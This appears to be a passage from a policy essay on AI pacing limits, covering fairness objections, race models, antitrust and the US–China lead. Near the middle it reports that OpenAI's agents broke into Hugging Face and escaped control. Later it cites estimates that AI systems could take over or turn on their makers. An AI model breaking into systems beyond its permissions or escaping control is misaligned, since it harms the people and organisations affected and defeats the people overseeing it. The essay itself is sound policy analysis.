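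Mowshowitz supports several of the principles but doubts they would constrain companies. He thinks a determined company could produce a risk report that satisfied the law but contained little information. By his account, Anthropic has already written one safety framework for California's SB 53 and another that it treats as the real one. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody knows how to reliably judge how dangerous a model will become. They fear that official approval would let companies carry on as before, according to Common Dreams (2026). Their argument is a strong objection to case-by-case testing but a much weaker one to a fixed waiting period, which applies even when nobody can tell whether the model is dangerous.

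The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The permanent ban is a capability ceiling, so an agency would need a way to tell when a model had reached it, though not while the pause lasted.

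Amodei rejects a pause partly because of authoritarian states, but also because he expects great benefits from AI and believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would discover that he was wrong. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, because the answer would separate Amodei's fear of losing to other countries from his view of the pause itself.

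It is also unclear whether Anthropic will support a strong law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says the company's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, that draft would override some state AI laws and prevent the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. This is evidence about Anthropic's intentions but not about whether a waiting period would work.

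Another objection is that companies would lose too much by waiting. At today's pace, a company would lose little directly from a 14-day wait, because its engineers can keep using the previous model, it can sell the new one from the first day, and all its chips stay in use. The loss grows with the speed of AI research. With T at 10 days, a 90-day wait would lose a company about nine tenths of the generations it could otherwise have built, along with any treatments or inventions they might have produced. But when research moves that fast, people would also have the least time to find a fault.

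A waiting period that binds only one company can also give its rivals an advantage. If Anthropic released a new model on the day training finished, a rival could use it for capabilities research for two weeks while Anthropic's own staff could not, unless Anthropic prohibited that use and could detect it.

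## The objection that a limit rewards the firms that ignore it

When only some companies follow a limit, the others can gain an advantage over them. Executives, small companies and competition officials all object that limits are unfair, but their complaints differ, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Three complaints about fairness

AI companies mostly complain that whoever complies loses ground:

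1. A company that keeps the limit improves its models more slowly than it otherwise would.
2. Some of its rivals won't keep the limit.
3. A company that improves more slowly than its rivals loses customers, staff and investors to them.
4. Therefore the limit takes business from companies that obey it and gives it to companies that don't.

Small companies and competition officials worry more that a limit favours large incumbents:

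1. Much of the cost of complying is the same for a small company as for a large one.
2. Large companies can afford that cost more easily, and they help to write the rules.
3. Therefore the limit keeps challengers out of the market.

A company can also complain about unequal costs, even if everyone obeys and nobody has lobbied:

1. Companies differ in how many spare chips and customers they have, and in how far ahead they are.
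2. The same limit therefore costs some of them much more than others.
3. A fair rule costs every competitor about the same.
4. Therefore a uniform limit is unfair.

Exempting small companies helps answer the complaint that a limit favors incumbents. But it strengthens the complaint that firms that comply will fall behind, because the exempt rivals can lawfully ignore the limit.

### Why quick detection matters

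Whether rivals keep to a limit depends partly on how soon others would notice a breach. Suppose two companies decide each month whether to keep to it. This table shows illustrative payoffs, with company A's first in each pair.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A breaks it | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two firms, A and B, can face a prisoner's dilemma when each decides whether to keep a limit. If B keeps it, A gets a payoff of 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 2 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. A does better by breaking the limit whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both break it and get 2 each when they could have had 3.

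The result can change if the companies meet month after month. Suppose that a company which detects a breach abandons the limit permanently. Let δ be the weight a company gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's, and let k be the number of months before its rival detects a breach. Then:

value of keeping the limit = 3 / (1 − δ)

value of breaking it = [4(1 − δ^k) + 2δ^k] / (1 − δ)

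A firm does at least as well by keeping the limit if δ^k ≥ 1/2, where k is the number of months detection takes. δ must be at least 0.50 if detection takes one month, about 0.84 if it takes four months, and about 0.94 if it takes a year.

The company that cheats gains one point a month until its rival notices (4 instead of 3) and loses one point a month after that (2 instead of 3). It is therefore better off keeping the limit if it cares at least as much about the time after detection as about the time before. Quick detection also protects the company that complied, which gets 0 instead of 3 each month until it notices. It loses 3 points if detection takes one month and 12 if it takes four.

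Ordinary commercial impatience matters little. A company that discounts the future by 10% a year would keep to the limit even if detection took seven years. But δ also falls if a company thinks the race might end soon. If it sees a 10% chance each month that someone will take a permanent lead, δ is at most 0.9, and detection has to come within six months. If the chance is 20%, detection has to come within three months. A larger payoff for cheating also makes the condition stricter. If the lone violator got 6 points instead of 4, δ would have to be at least 0.93 with a four-month delay.

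Quick detection therefore weakens the premise that rivals won't keep the limit, but it doesn't help against a rival that never accepted the limit, and it can't restore ground that a company has lost. The retaliation in this game is also dangerous, because it leaves both companies ignoring a limit meant to protect the public. One false alarm would have the same effect. A regulator can avoid this by punishing only the violator.

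### Races in which everyone can lose

The simple game leaves out the chance of a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) made that chance central to an early model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

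The quantities µ and e also matter. Teams draw their capabilities at random from the range 0 to µ, so when µ is high, skill counts for more than risk-taking. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it would mind a disaster).

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and if it does win, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

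s = µ / (en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams raise it to 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk disappears.

In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team race, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if both teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind takes more risks. Two features of the model weaken its apparent conflict with the case for quick detection. The teams race only once, so neither can respond to what a rival did last month. They also learn about each other's capabilities, whereas enforcing a limit requires information about compliance. An inspector could reduce the danger by reporting only whether each company is keeping the limit, and not how capable its unreleased models are.

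Later models add time and different kinds of risk. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers have higher costs and move more slowly, and the risk falls only on the developer that cut corners, so it is more like a company losing its permit than a disaster that harms everyone. The model treats races that will end soon separately from long ones. That distinction also matters in the repeated game, because there is little time left to punish a cheat when a race is about to end.

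*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, they can't sustain pacing. When it is high, racing without restraint is not an equilibrium (an outcome in which neither company would gain by changing its behavior alone). At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are possible, and the companies may race even though both would earn more by pacing.

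One of their examples shows why the leader can't escape this middle range by slowing down unilaterally. If its rival races throughout, a leader that slows until the rival catches up and then resumes racing earns about 1.5% less than one that races from the start. The difference is small, but it is enough to keep a company that cares only about profit racing.

Secrecy makes pacing harder in the same middle range. A company can build a lead while its work is hidden and keep it after its rival finds out. For example, if pacing means working at half speed and detection takes six months, a company that secretly works at full speed gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay in detection. They also find that faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, so funding more of it could help keep a limit in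 place.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider companies that can't restart once they stop. Each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. If they trust each other's rationality too little, they race until disaster. With moderate trust, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because a company loses less by waiting for the other to stop. Stopping without waiting makes sense again only when detection becomes fast enough.

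That paper quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when someone asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. If they meant it, the companies aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would rather race while the others pause.

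In the illustrative game, the risk of disaster could produce such preferences. Suppose a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. If breaking the limit alone carries more than a 25% chance of disaster, the lone violator's 4 points are worth less than 3 on average, so it would rather keep the limit as long as its rival does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the prisoner's-dilemma reading on similar grounds. It argues that racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) increases risks and makes opponents more likely to race, and that people may overestimate the benefits of racing.

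None of these models measures how much risk the companies themselves see. An executive who puts the chance of disaster at 1% has almost the same reasons to race as one who ignores it.

### What companies did in 2026

Events in 2026 give some evidence about whether a company can slow down alone. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, slowed its development more broadly and paused work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The training pause lasted two weeks (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Reuters reported in September that the company had also dropped its planned release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

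Anthropic said in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the tasks its models practise on) for several weeks. It later delayed its next flagship model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft and to improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

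Anthropic had moved in the other direction that February, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had in effect accepted the objection that a firm that pauses loses ground to those that don't.

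Rivals kept releasing models. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, during the weeks of OpenAI's restrictions, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*. Google announced its new frontier model on 30 September, two days after the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. OpenAI also kept releasing models, and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*.

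These halts are evidence against the claim that no company can slow down by itself. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Musk would never slow down. Two of the leading companies have since slowed down for weeks at a time, although Musk's company isn't one of them.

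But the halts don't show that a company could keep a long limit alone without falling behind its rivals. They were short, and each company chose its own terms. OpenAI had just lost control of its agents, so it had strong reasons to stop regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic's delay is better evidence because it didn't follow an incident, but smaller-scale research continued. Nobody has published a measurement of how far either company fell behind. The releases by SpaceXAI and Google don't show that rivals exploited the halts either, since training a frontier model takes months and both companies must have started long before.

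### When competitors agree to slow down

Companies could try to avoid the prisoner's dilemma by signing an agreement, but that might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. For most agreements between competitors, courts weigh the benefits against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without considering the reasons for them, and an agreement to restrict output is a standard example. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause has this form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

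Competition law can also apply to agreements about technology. Loupia (2026) notes in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that the European Union has fined carmakers over emissions technology.

The legal risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a company pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other companies then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but a serious risk if they sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

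A serious pause needs firm commitments, notices to the other companies, verification and consequences for cheating. These also make it easier to prove that an agreement exists, so a lawyer suing the companies would want to find evidence of them.

Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. A court might treat a catastrophic risk differently, but a company would find out only after years of litigation, and could have to pay triple damages.

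Amodei called for pacing in his first essay, published on 12 September, and asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Hassabis, Musk and Altman endorsed variations within hours. Nine days later, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. Public support doesn't prove that the companies agreed on anything, but the suit shows that they can be sued before they sign a document.

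A statute would solve this problem most cleanly. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold, companies that stopped would be obeying the law and wouldn't need an agreement with each other. Felstead favours a statute but considers it the least likely option in the near term.

Government approval is quicker but protects companies less. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge the plan. Stanley Woodward, the head of its Antitrust Division, has offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. But a letter doesn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. A new head of the division might also take a different view, and President Trump nominated one in July, according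 to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

Existing antitrust protections don't fit the problem well. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. It reduces the antitrust risks of joint research, but a promise to do less research is a different kind of arrangement. A 2014 government statement offers reassurance to companies that share technical information about cyberattacks, so it may be a model for warning competitors about a dangerous fault. Mondaq notes that the statement doesn't necessarily settle whether competitors can agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

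Companies can also make parallel promises, with each announcing its own limit and deciding alone whether to keep it. This is the safest course legally, because Section 1 requires an agreement, but it is also the weakest, because any company can withdraw its promise, as Anthropic did in February. A promise that takes effect only if rivals make the same promise may look like an offer, and a rival that publicly accepts it could help create the agreement the law prohibits.

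Officials and antitrust experts mostly oppose a special exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Antitrust Division before the current administration, says that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. That may be true of joint tests, but it doesn't settle whether competitors may agree to do less research. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts, the most common of which was that companies need official guidance but no exemption. The experts' answers are anonymous and the Chamber is a business lobby, so the panel is a weak guide to opinion in the profession. One member made the good objection that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition.

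### Does a limit protect large companies?

AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with such an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that incumbents would be protecting themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The wider worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains enough influence over its regulator to shape the rules for its own benefit.

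The premise about fixed costs is right for some duties. Suppose that audits, reports and records cost every company $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion, 4% for one earning $500 million and 40% for one earning $50 million.

A size threshold can exempt the smallest companies. Anthropic proposed one in June for mandatory safety testing, according to Quartz (2026). It would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. California's SB 53 and New York's frontier model law, the RAISE Act, also use a revenue threshold of $500 million. According to Lawfare, startups say such thresholds don't spare them the burden. A small company may need the same records as a covered company to sell to a large customer or to prepare for growth.

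Thresholds can also exempt companies able to train very large models. A company with no revenue that spent $900 million a year on research would fall outside Anthropic's proposal. If it spent all of that on chips at an illustrative $2 per H100-equivalent hour, it could run about 51,000 of them all year. If each chip completed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they could reach California's training threshold of 10^26 operations in about eight weeks. A threshold based on compute alone would cover this company but not a small business that only uses other companies' models.

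It is less clear that a limit on research keeps challengers out. A limit that applies only at the frontier slows the leader first, while companies further behind can keep working until they catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower works at full speed while the leader eventually waits for it. But the limit stops the follower from overtaking. It therefore hurts an incumbent whose main advantage is a better model, but may help one whose advantage is its customers, data centres or brand.

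Suspicion about companies' motives is reasonable. Scientific American notes that Anthropic's June call for the option to pause came days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. But a rule can still reduce the risk even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI". Kahn replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

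Incumbents are more likely to capture the regulator if they can decide what counts as a breach or who gets an exception. A drafter can reduce this risk by writing a formula that officials apply to everyone and by keeping companies out of decisions about their competitors. The formula should also not come with an antitrust exemption, since competitors that are allowed to discuss how fast to do research could easily go on to discuss prices.

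### When the same rule costs companies different amounts

The complaint about unequal burdens is right that the same limit can affect companies very differently. Under a 15% cap on capabilities research, a company that uses 64% of its compute for such research has to cut that share by more than three quarters. A company that uses 20% has to cut its share by only a quarter, because it already uses most of its chips to serve customers. A waiting period hurts a company less if its previous model is nearly as good as the new one.

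A limit's effect on the leading company depends on whether its rivals also follow it. If a company with a three-month lead stops alone for six weeks, it loses about half that lead, while a company in last place has no lead to lose. If every company stops for the same six weeks, the leader keeps its position and its rivals lose time they could have used to catch up.

The objection's weaker premise is that a fair rule burdens everyone about equally. A speed limit restricts the owner of a fast car more than the owner of a slow one, and few people would call that a reason to abolish it. If the purpose of a limit is to slow dangerous research, the company doing the most of that research should expect to give up the most.

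Companies have a better complaint when a limit burdens some more than others for reasons unrelated to risk. Two companies might do equally dangerous research, but only one has the spare chips to evade a limit on hours. Counting chip-hours instead removes that advantage. Phasing in the limit would give a company with few customers time to find more before it had to turn off chips. Both changes bring each company's burden closer to the risk it creates, though neither makes the burdens equal.

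### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on lost ground | Effect on small companies | Effect on unequal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uniform rule | Protects companies that comply if officials detect breaches quickly | Fixed costs weigh most heavily on them | Differences remain |
| A size threshold | Exempt rivals can catch up or overtake | Spares those below it, at least formally | Large differences between companies just above and below it |
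| Conditional promises | Nobody has to slow down alone, but everyone may wait | Little effect, unless large companies set the terms for everyone | Each company can refuse terms that cost it too much |
| A "race to the top" | Helps with practices that attract staff or customers | They can gain a reputation by going first | Companies adopt what they can afford |

A conditional promise addresses the complaint about lost ground most directly. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But every company can make this promise without anyone slowing down, much as the companies Fudenberg and Koh describe each want to stop second. A better promise would name the limit, the companies that must join, and the date the limit takes effect once they have joined. This would leave less room for delay, but it would also look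 more like an agreement in restraint of trade, so it would probably need government approval.

Amodei's "race to the top" means showing that a responsible practice is possible and letting competition for staff, customers and good publicity spread it, with no need for an agreement. He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

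Leading by example probably works for practices that don't put a company far behind its rivals. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising access for embedded evaluators, for example, although Mowshowitz reports that neither has given the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. A long limit on research is harder to spread this way, because a rival that copies it gains some goodwill but gives up the advantage it would have had over the company that went first. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI to lead by example, which encourages others to race as well. Amodei acknowledges this tension and says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

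A uniform statutory rule is the best way to keep companies that comply from falling behind domestic rivals that don't, provided that inspectors can detect breaches within weeks. It also avoids the antitrust problem raised by an agreement between companies. Its compute threshold should be low enough to cover every company that could reach the frontier, and public money could pay for smaller companies' audits. Conditional promises and unilateral halts are useful until such a law exists, because they let companies test a limit before it binds everyone. None of these remedies binds competitors in other countries.

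## Limits when competitors abroad are not bound

A country can pass a law that binds every AI developer within its borders, but foreign companies can carry on as before. Critics think this defeats the purpose of national limits. They argue that if the United States slows its own companies, Chinese companies will keep going and catch up within months. In their view, the world will then get the same dangerous systems at almost the same time, from developers who accepted no restraint, and the United States will have lost the lead that gave it a say in how others build and use AI.

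This objection is more serious than the complaint that compliant firms lose business, because it concerns the public. If it is right, a government should reject a national limit even when every domestic company would willingly comply.

### Who makes the objection

President Trump strongly opposes both pacing and binding AI rules, according to Wiblin. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026). When Amodei called for a legal speed limit in November, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) added sarcastically, "which we're sure China will do too". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises a view it finds among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence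 will win by using it for strategic gain.

Many people who want limits accept part of the objection about foreign competitors. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and Anthropic's policy paper on the United States and China in 2028 argues that democracies must lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for a worldwide halt, but they also expect other countries to carry on if only the cautious ones stop. The main disagreement is over whether a country can slow down for a while without falling too far behind.

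Outside the United States and China, the worry is about depending on both of them for AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) urges "bridge powers" to build frontier AI together before those two countries consolidate their position. A limit that only the bridge powers adopted would leave them further behind.

### How large the American lead is

The AI Futures Project estimated in August that American models were about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones in raw capability. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says the leading American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the closest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. These estimates are rough, but they all suggest the lead is probably less than a year.

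For a country with no frontier developer, the gap that matters is between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Open-weight developers have come close to the frontier with fairly small training runs. Scher and colleagues counted DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B among the near-frontier models of 2025, and put their training at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations respectively, at most a twentieth of California's threshold. A new limit wouldn't remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

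The American lead in chips is much larger. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* says the United States controls about 75% of global AI compute. It expected American companies to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and China nearly $100 billion. An analysis that Anthropic cites predicts that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will reach 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic lobbies for tighter chip controls, so it had reason to choose a striking figure. It attributes the small gap between American and Chinese models to chip smuggling, the use of American chips in foreign data centres, and copying.

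Licensing decisions could change this balance quickly. By 11 May the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues. If each performed as well as an H100, they would nearly equal the million chips that a leading American laboratory has. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China.

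### Comparing the lead with the delay

Whether a limit would use up the lead depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. Suppose American and Chinese companies now advance at the same speed, with the Americans L months ahead. A limit then delays the Americans by D months. Let o be the share of Chinese progress that doesn't depend on American work. The copied share slows down with the leader, so only the independent share closes the gap:

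remaining lead = L − o × D

The table shows the result for a lead of six months. All the values are illustrative.

| Delay caused by the limit | Nothing copied (o = 1) | Half copied (o = 0.5) | Three quarters copied (o = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 4.5 months ahead | 5.3 months ahead | 5.6 months ahead |
| 6 months | Level | 3 months ahead | 4.5 months ahead |
| 12 months | 6 months behind | Level | 3 months ahead |

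A six-week delay like Anthropic's uses up little of the lead in any column of the table. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research would cause a year's delay, which uses up the whole lead even if half of Chinese companies' progress comes from copying. The objection is therefore weak against short waits but strong against a long national slowdown.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If the US lead is four to eight months, that implies that China makes between a third and two thirds of its progress without copying. Scher and colleagues estimate that catching up would take six months, which would fit a six-month US lead if China copied nothing.

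This calculation treats every month of progress as equal. If AI speeds up AI research, a six-month lead will mean a larger gap in ability than it does now, and falling behind will be a greater disadvantage. But a follower that catches up has nobody left to copy, so it would pull ahead more slowly than it caught up.

### Distillation and theft

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions or tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer gets the benefit of the stronger model's training without paying for the research behind it. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to TokenFeed's *Anthropic warns Washington win the AI race or lose the ending*. The accusation comes from a competitor, and the number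 of exchanges doesn't show how much any copying improved the Chinese models.

Theft can transfer much more, because someone who steals a model's weights can run the model itself, including one its maker never released. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. If so, he says, it has more extensive access to frontier models than the US government does.

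Daniel Kokotajlo concludes that the United States should regulate at home before inviting China to match it, because slowing American companies also slows the Chinese companies that depend on their work (Rodriguez and Cox (2026)). The AI Futures Project adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state. If a company raced to build a very capable model, China could therefore steal it almost at once, while a company that slowed down and improved its security first might end up with a larger lead.

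The benefit of a limit depends on what it restricts. Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't hinder distillers, because the company can still sell a new model from the first day. Its pause on general releases gives distillers no access to new models, but thieves could still steal them.

### Measuring how much followers copy

In principle, a government could estimate the independent share by dividing the change in the gap by the length of a delay, but the halts of 2026 were too short for this. A six-week delay to the whole American frontier would shrink the gap by six weeks if Chinese companies copied nothing and by three weeks if they copied half. Current estimates of the gap vary by months, so a three-week difference can't be measured.

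Other evidence would tell more:

- Whether Chinese models improve more slowly after an American company shuts down a large group of fraudulent accounts, especially at the tasks those accounts had been requesting.
- Whether Chinese companies match a new ability before any American company has released a model that has it. If they repeatedly did, copying would explain little of their progress.
- How well their models do on private tests written after training, since a model that has learned another's answers may cope less well with unfamiliar problems.
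- How much compute they use. If a company matches an American model with far less compute than its own methods can explain, it has probably copied something.

American companies hold much of the first kind of evidence, and a law could require them to report it to the government. Intelligence agencies would have to find out about stolen weights. Without such evidence, a drafter who assumes that half of Chinese companies' progress comes from copying could be wrong by six months for every year of delay.

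### What the lead is for

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks what a lead in AI consists of, how long it must last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. Manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of them, he doubts that the United States would still control it.

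A lead in AI helps against a foreign government that would use AI as a weapon, but it doesn't protect against an AI that escapes its makers, and hurrying to preserve the lead makes such an escape more likely. Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. In an example with deliberately rough numbers, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of a permanent AI takeover at 75% if companies go at full speed, and at around 40% if the United States regulates them as strictly as it can while staying ahead of China. On those numbers, a national limit would be well worth having, but most of the danger would remain.

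### When the same company moves the work abroad

Leakage can also happen within a company. Suppose a law caps capabilities research in American data centres at 3.6 million chip-hours a day. A company could use its full allowance at home and run another two million chip-hours in a rented data centre in Southeast Asia, with the same engineers directing the work from California. Its total would be 56% above the cap, though its American records would show full compliance.

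Chinese developers have already got round export controls by renting chips abroad. On 23 November, a week after its rule on such rentals, the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which means American exporters generally need a licence to supply them. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer that faced allegations of helping to provide restricted chips to China.

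The most direct remedy is to apply limits to companies rather than to individual data centres. Anthropic already restricts its customers by ownership. In September 2025 it barred companies anywhere in the world from using its models if owners headquartered in China or another restricted region held a majority stake, according to Chhabra (2025), who testified for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. A limit on research could likewise cover every data centre that a company or its subsidiaries use. Majority ownership is too narrow a test, though, because a company could hold 49% of a foreign venture and still direct its work. The rule should also count any outside compute whose results go back into the company's models.

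A government can also require companies to obey the limit everywhere as a condition of selling in its market. A company that wanted American customers would then have to obey it in Singapore as well as in Texas. This would work on a company that needs the revenue, but not on one that sells only at home or can rely on government funding.

Restricting chip exports can influence countries as well as companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would certify national rules on frontier AI, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes an agreement whose members would restrict exports of high-end hardware to non-members and give each other technical support. Either scheme would give countries a reason to adopt the limit instead of hosting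 developers who want to avoid it.

In Congress, the AI OVERWATCH Act would go further and permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Parekh notes that Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have disagreed over China all year. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the United States can control in the gap. Wiblin thinks stronger controls would also help the United States negotiate a treaty. That seems right for controls the United States is willing to lift, but China would gain nothing by agreeing to a limit if the ban were permanent.

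A limit can include a clause that suspends it if rivals don't match it. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, and tighten its rules if China adopted similar ones. Such a clause has to allow for the time needed to measure the American lead and restart research. During a complete halt, the lead would shrink by half a month each month if half of Chinese companies' progress had come from copying American ones, and by a full month if none had. If officials needed three months to confirm that the lead had shrunk and restart research, and wanted at least three months of lead left, they would have to act when the lead fell to between 4.5 and six months. If the lead was six months at the start and Chinese companies had copied nothing, the clause would suspend the limit on its first day.

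Companies under the limit would also have a reason to exaggerate how close their rivals are. The clause suspending the limit should therefore name an independent body to judge this using a fixed set of tests. The suspension should end automatically once the rival accepts the same limit.

### A worldwide halt

An international agreement would answer the objection more fully, because it would bind the competitors too. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted one that could last for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

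If each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier examples, 16 unmonitored chips would reach the lower threshold in 18 days and the upper one in about five years. But the computing needed to reach a given ability has fallen about threefold a year. If that trend continued for five years, a run at the upper threshold would match one of about 2.4 × 10^26 operations today. The draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms, which its authors admit is controversial. They think the ban would directly affect only the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do such research.

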